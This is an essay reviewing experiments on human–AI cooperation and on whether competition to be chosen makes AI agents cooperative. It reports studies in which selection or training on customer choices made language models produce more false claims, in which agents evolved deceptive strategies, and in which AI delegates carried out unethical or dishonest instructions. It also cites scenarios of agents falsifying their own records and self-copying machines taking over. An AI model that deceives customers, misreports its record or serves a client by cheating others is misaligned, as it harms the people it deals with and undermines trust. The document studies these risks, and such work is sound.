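The payoffs show why a single conversation could have such a large effect. A player who defects against a cooperator gains 7 points immediately. If the partner then defects for the rest of the game, the player gets 17 points a round instead of 30, a loss of 52 points over the expected four further rounds. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile if the partner also intends to cooperate. The main risk is that the partner does not, and a conversation beforehand can remove much of that doubt. The AI rarely defected first, so there was little left to discuss later.

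When participants could chat before every round, their most common strategy was tit-for-tat with a person (40% of participants) and unconditional cooperation with the AI (also 40%). This is close to the opposite of a machine penalty. But the two strategies are hard to tell apart when nobody defects, because both then cooperate every round.

Anwar and Georgalos found no penalty when people could talk, but their experiment doesn't show that talking removes the penalty, because it did not include a group of people playing each other without chat. Cooperation with the AI was much lower without chat, but cooperation between people might have been just as low. The bargaining game allowed no conversation, which may be one reason its penalty was so clear.

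The penalty also disappears when people cannot direct it at the machine. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) had 236 people play a public goods game in groups of four. The fourth member was a simple program, labelled either as a human or as an AI. Each member had 100 tokens a round, and the experimenters multiplied the common pot by 1.5. Participants saw only the group's total contribution, not each member's.

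Contributions were almost the same under both labels, and a formal test ruled out a difference of more than 5 tokens. Each contributed token returned 0.375 tokens to every member, so anyone who wanted to give less to the AI also had to give less to the other two people in the group, who would have borne two thirds of the loss to others. Mutzner and colleagues offer a related explanation, that people could not tell who had contributed what and so responded to the group's behaviour instead of the label.

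The contrast matters for partner choice because a chooser must be able to identify candidates and treat them differently, which this game did not allow. AI agents are therefore most exposed to the penalty in the settings where they could also benefit most from a good reputation. Godazgar and colleagues cite other work in which the label had a small or undetectable effect when agents acted fairly or when people shared norms of cooperation.

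Some people can also avoid the penalty by hiding their use of AI. *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) describes experiments in which AI made decisions for people in social games. Partners who knew this showed less trust, fairness and cooperation, and everyone ended up worse off. When partners were unsure whether an AI was involved, they behaved normally, and people often used AI secretly.

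Hiding that an agent is an AI makes sense for someone who expects to deal with each partner only once. But it prevents choosers from learning which candidates are reliable, as happened when the bots were hidden. The law may also restrict it, since Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires disclosure in many cases. Reliable agents eventually gained from being identified in the trust experiment, so those who deploy them would have less reason to oppose such a rule than those who deploy unreliable ones.

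## Whether competition to be chosen would make AI agents cooperative

Choosers in the trust experiment learned to pick the bots that returned more money, but being picked did not make those bots more common or change how they behaved. Organisms that partners choose tend to leave more offspring, and competition could make AI agents cooperative only if being chosen had a comparable effect on them. The argument that it will has five premises:

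1. People have several agents to choose from, and these differ in how they treat partners.
2. People can tell which agents treat them well.
3. People can leave an agent that treats them badly.
4. Being chosen makes an agent's traits more common, through revenue, training or copying.
5. The trait that spreads is cooperation itself, not a cue that choosers mistake for it.

### Agents that treat people differently

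Developers already restrict their models in different ways. Ao and Wu note in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic combine fixed rules with behaviour that customers can adjust, while xAI's policy puts more weight on user control. Models also behave differently from one another in social dilemmas. In a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, language models played a repeated game in which players could donate resources to each other. After each of ten generations, the most successful half survived and passed advice to newcomers. Cooperation rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, fell among GPT-4o agents and did not reliably rise among Gemini 1.5 agents.

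But choosers may have less variety than the number of products suggests, because a hundred shopping assistants that run on the same model with similar instructions offer about as much choice as one. Nearly all the language models in the trust experiment were more generous than people, so a chooser might also gain much less by picking one bot over another than by picking a bot over a person.

### Telling good agents from bad ones

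Much of what an agent does for its user is harder to see than a repayment in the trust game. If an agent books a flight that costs £20 more than the cheapest because the airline pays a commission, the user can find out only by repeating the search.

Public records could help, but Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that AI agents do not yet have systems like those that identify and register people and firms. They add that agents might be able to erase or falsify their own records. One technical standard, the Agent2Agent Protocol, requires an agent to publish a card with its provider, version and capabilities, but Ao and Wu observe that the card doesn't certify what the agent will refuse to do.

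Copying makes agents easier to judge in one respect, because a report about one copy applies to every copy. If an agent cheats all its customers in the same way and only one in 1,000 notices, a single customer will probably never find out alone, but about ten out of 10,000 will notice and can report it. These reports become less useful when the developer updates the agent, since the new version may behave differently.

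Reputation may also need support from partner control. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) describes simulated online markets in which language models acted as sellers. When buyers could rely only on reputations, the level of deception was similar whether sellers faced rising fees, a price war or debt. Adding warranties protected buyers under most of these pressures, though less well in a price war. A warranty helps even a buyer who chose badly, because it makes the seller pay for a bad deal.

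### The cost of leaving

Choosers in the trust game could freely change candidates every round. Someone who has used an agent for a year may have to move files, reconnect accounts and teach a new agent their preferences in order to switch. This work makes leaving less attractive, so the current provider can offer less.

Suppose an agent and its rival are each worth 10 points a month to a user, and switching loses the user 24 points. A user who plans one year ahead should stay as long as the agent provides at least 8 points a month. A user who plans two years ahead should leave once it provides less than 9. The provider can therefore take up to 2 points a month from the first user, or 1 from the second, without losing the customer, even though an equally good rival is available.

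Competition for new customers can stay fierce in such a market. The rival could offer a welcome gift of 24 points, but it would then have a reason to recover them once the customer had settled in. New customers are therefore treated better than established ones, and an experiment with short relationships would show only the better treatment.

An agent that remembers its user's habits becomes more useful and, for the same reason, harder to replace. If users could take their history to another agent, the first would have to keep serving them well to retain them.

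### What being chosen makes more common

Revenue is the most obvious way for a chosen agent's traits to spread, because developers tend to keep and extend products that sell. But customers choose a whole product, and honesty is only one part of it. Suppose agent A costs 10 points a month and deceives its user in 1% of tasks, while agent B costs 8 and deceives its user in 3%. If the user has one task a month and loses 50 points to each deception, A's expected total cost is 10.5 points a month and B's is 9.5. A fully informed customer should pick B, so the less honest agent becomes more common.

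Selection can also change traits that nobody pays for. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) created populations of 20 agents that answered the same arithmetic question each round for 25 rounds. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the instructions given to a model before each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, with a reworded copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents.

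The researchers compared two markets. One fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, so an agent had to be right at least 80% of the time to avoid losing money. The other ignored mistakes but charged 1 unit per token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. In a third, neutral condition, chance decided which agents to remove and copy. The table gives averages over ten runs:

| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per agent, first round | Tokens per agent, last round |
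|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for text | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Charging for text made accuracy collapse because the model needed to write out its working to get the sums right. The prompts that survived included "Silence is mandatory". The agents did not know the payment rule, received no feedback and had no memory, so none of them was trying to cut corners. Accuracy in the neutral condition seems to have drifted upwards, though not significantly, so the collapse probably happened even though rewording tended to improve the prompts. In eight of the ten runs with charges for text, the whole final population descended from one founder, which shows that selection can quickly remove the variety that choice depends on.

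The experiment had no customers choosing between agents. A customer who checked the sums would have stopped using an agent that was right 10% of the time, so the result applies to work that customers don't check. Pilgrim and colleagues note that most real AI systems have to economise on tokens.

Market selection did better when payment depended on useful work. In one auction system, agents bid for the right to take the next step of a task.

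Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, gave each agent a fixed bid and a condition for when to make it. The highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. The agent that completes the task collects the reward.

Suppose a planner bids 2, an executor bids 3 and a verifier bids 4, and a correct answer earns 10. The planner pays 2 to the house and receives 3 from the executor, the executor pays 3 and receives 4, and the verifier pays 4 and receives 10, so all three gain. If the answer is wrong, the verifier loses 4, while the other two still gain 1 each. Bad planning becomes unprofitable only after the agents that used to follow the planner have gone bankrupt. Rich agents produce altered copies, and new agents replace bankrupt ones.

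This system averaged 52.5% on a benchmark of financial research questions, compared with 45.0% for a single agent with all the tools. Qi and colleagues also added an agent with every tool to a population of specialists with one tool each. The generalist multiplied briefly, then shrank back to a single copy, while two kinds of specialist grew to between five and eight copies. Useful specialists can therefore survive competition from a generalist.

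The gains are less impressive in mathematics. The reported 57.0% on a set of competition problems came from the best run, and the average of 43.9% was below the 51.9% that a single unrestricted agent scored. The reward was for completing tasks, so the study shows that selection can favour usefulness but does not show that it favours honesty.

### Cooperation or its cue

Training gives a developer a more direct way to turn customers' choices into behaviour. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write competing sales pitches for real products. GPT-4o mini played twenty customers with different life stories, who said which pitch they preferred. El and Zou then trained each model on the pitches most customers picked. In one version, which they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. They repeated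 the procedure with election statements and social media posts.

The trained models then competed with the untrained ones on new material, and GPT-4o checked the messages for false claims. The results for text feedback were:

| Task and model | Contests the trained model won | Messages with false claims, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
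| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to be truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material.

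Some of these increases are weak evidence. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% rise in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14.0% is Llama's increase in the table. GPT-4o checked those pitches three times, and in two of the checks it flagged exactly the same share from the trained and untrained models, so the whole increase comes from the third. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive while winning almost no extra customers, which suggests that some of the change was a side effect of further training. A model trained on randomly chosen pitches would show how much, as the neutral condition did in the arithmetic market.

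A second simulated audience was described by age, education and income instead of life stories. With this audience, sales misrepresentation rose by 18% on average and populist rhetoric in elections by 19%. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The evidence is therefore stronger for the increases in misrepresentation and populism.

The simulated customers never received the product, so a false claim could persuade them without later disappointing them. El and Zou also showed pairs of product descriptions to people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, but these people also saw only the descriptions. The experiment is a fair model of a first purchase from a stranger, but a much weaker model of trade with customers who can choose whether to return. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise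 fabrications.

Agents can also become more deceptive without being selected from a population. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents revised their own strategies while competing for contracts. They moved towards deception even where honest strategies could succeed, and the deceptive strategies transferred better to new tasks. One plausible reason is that an agent can exaggerate its experience for any contract, but a real skill is relevant to only some.

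### How AI agents differ from organisms as traders

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) draws a structural analogy between biological mutualism and human–AI relations. It argues that relations are more stable when both sides gain, neither can push all the burdens onto others, and sanctions and exit are possible. The paper offers theory and simulation but no data on people. Human–AI relations also differ from biological mutualism in ways that change what competition can do.

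A cleaner fish can't attend to every client on the reef, and the snake's nest has room for one bird. But a developer can run another copy of an AI agent whenever demand rises and pays only for the computing. The most popular agent could therefore serve nearly everyone. This raises the reward for being slightly better than rivals, but it may leave choosers with no other agents to compare it with.

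An agent gives up so little by being chosen that it also has no need to be choosy. The generous people in Roberts's model choose their partners, but an agent that accepts every customer serves honest and dishonest people alike. Competition of this kind therefore puts pressure on agents to cooperate, but not on their users.

An agent may lose nothing by being generous. The bots in the trust experiment gave away points that had no value to them. But a company that pays for its agent's refunds has a reason to make the agent less generous, and it decides how the agent behaves.

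Selection may then act on the developer. If customers leave, the firm loses money and can retrain or replace the agent. This could make competition work much faster than natural selection, since a firm can change every copy in a day. The ability to change agents also lets the firm lower their quality after customers have committed, which Noë and Hammerstein's model ruled out.

It is also unclear whether supply and demand would favour the people choosing among agents. Copies of agents are plentiful, which should help them, but a few firms supply the leading models. Hadfield and Koh explain that the number of firms could stay small because a firm whose agents improve with the data they generate may have falling costs as it grows.

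Customers can get good terms even when there are few suppliers, since two competing birds were enough to give the snake a long-tailed partner. But firms that meet repeatedly may stop outbidding each other. Hadfield and Koh report that independent pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices above the competitive level in simulations, and they cite evidence from German petrol stations. So we can't tell from theory alone which side will get the better terms. That depends on whether suppliers compete or collude, and on how easily customers can leave.

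### Agents that cheat for the people who choose them

Other people could end up worse off even if all five premises hold. Suppose an honest agent wins its client 10 points in a negotiation, while one that lies wins 14 and leaves the other side 6 points worse off than the honest agent would. A client who cares only about the result should pick the liar, and by doing so treats it as a cooperative partner.

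People do delegate dishonesty to machines. Ao and Wu summarise experiments on this that Köbis and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. People requested more dishonesty when they could give a machine a general goal or training examples than when they had to specify each action. Machines were also much more likely than human delegates to carry out fully unethical instructions. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) predicts that dishonesty will increase as delegation spreads, partly because developers design current systems to please the user. An agent selected for pleasing its user would have the same problem.

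Some clients will avoid a ruthless agent in case it cheats them as well, just as people infer from a friend's cruelty to strangers that the friend might mistreat them too. But this inference may not hold for AI agents, because a developer can build one that is loyal to its client and dishonest with everyone else.

Ao and Wu modelled a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma that people play through AI agents. Each player chooses an agent and can see which kind the other has chosen. A "moral" AI always cooperates, while an unconstrained one leaves the decision to its user. Some players are selfish. Others are conditional cooperators, who prefer mutual cooperation to cheating but defect if they expect the other player to defect.

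Take the payoffs used earlier, and let conditional cooperators value mutual cooperation at 4 points instead of 2. They will then cooperate with a stranger only if the chance of cooperation in return is at least 50%. If they make up 40% of the population, nobody cooperates without AI and everyone earns 0. Once moral AI is available, the model's conditions imply that 62.5% of conditional cooperators use it, because other conditional cooperators who see it will cooperate. Average material payoffs become:

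| Person | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator with moral AI | 0.2 |
| Conditional cooperator with unconstrained AI | 0.5 |
| Selfish person with unconstrained AI | 0.75 |

Everyone does better than before, but selfish people gain most because they can exploit anyone whose agent must cooperate. If higher earners become more common, the share of conditional cooperators falls, and once it reaches 20%, nobody has a reason to use moral AI any more.

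In Ao and Wu's model, partner choice lets people refuse to deal with users of unconstrained AI, and there is then an equilibrium in which everyone adopts moral AI and earns the same. But other equilibria exist in which selfish people keep their advantage, so being able to refuse doesn't guarantee this result. Refusal also protects only the people taking part in a deal. It doesn't help a voter misled by a campaign's agent, or a taxpayer who covers someone else's false claim, because neither has a deal to refuse.

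### The case for and against market selection

Defenders of markets can argue that users' choices combine what many people know. Qi and colleagues draw on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices coordinate information no central authority could collect. Millions of users know whether an agent solved their particular problem, and no developer could reproduce all of those tests. The argument is good for qualities that users experience for themselves, and the trust experiment supports it.

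Critics doubt that the qualities users notice are the ones that matter. Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that unconstrained agents may have a competitive advantage, because they can behave responsibly when it is useful without giving up profitable actions that constraints would rule out. Hadfield and Koh describe an extreme model by Ely and Szentes in which some machines tend to make copies of themselves instead of goods for people. If buyers cannot reliably distinguish these machines from good ones, the self-copying machines take over and human consumption falls to zero.

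*Domesticated, not feral*, Maarten Boudry's 2026 reply to warnings about evolvable AI, questions whether the evolutionary comparison is apt at all. If people decide which agents to copy, selection resembles animal breeding more than natural selection. That gives people more control, but breeders who judge dogs by appearance can still produce unhealthy dogs. The arithmetic market similarly produced wrong answers that nobody in it wanted.

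### What the studies have tested

The studies have tested parts of the argument separately:

| Prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| People learn to pick agents that treat them better | Supported in a trust game with real choosers who could see which candidates were bots |
| Selection spreads whatever earns money | Supported in the simulations of Pilgrim and colleagues and Qi and colleagues |
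| Training on customers' first impressions increases deception | Partly supported by El and Zou, most clearly for misrepresentation and populism |
| Refusing to deal with unconstrained agents protects cooperators | True in some equilibria of Ao and Wu's model, with no experiment |
| Agents become more generous when rivals are generous | Untested in these studies, since the bots in the trust game could not respond to rivals |
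| Switching costs lead agents to treat existing users worse | Untested in these studies |

A single experiment could test most of the chain. People would hire named agents over many rounds, learning some results immediately and others later. The next generation of agents would get its instructions from the agents hired most often or, in a comparison group, from agents picked at random. Some participants would have to pay to switch agents. The experimenters would also record losses to people outside each deal, since an agent could become more popular while those losses grew.
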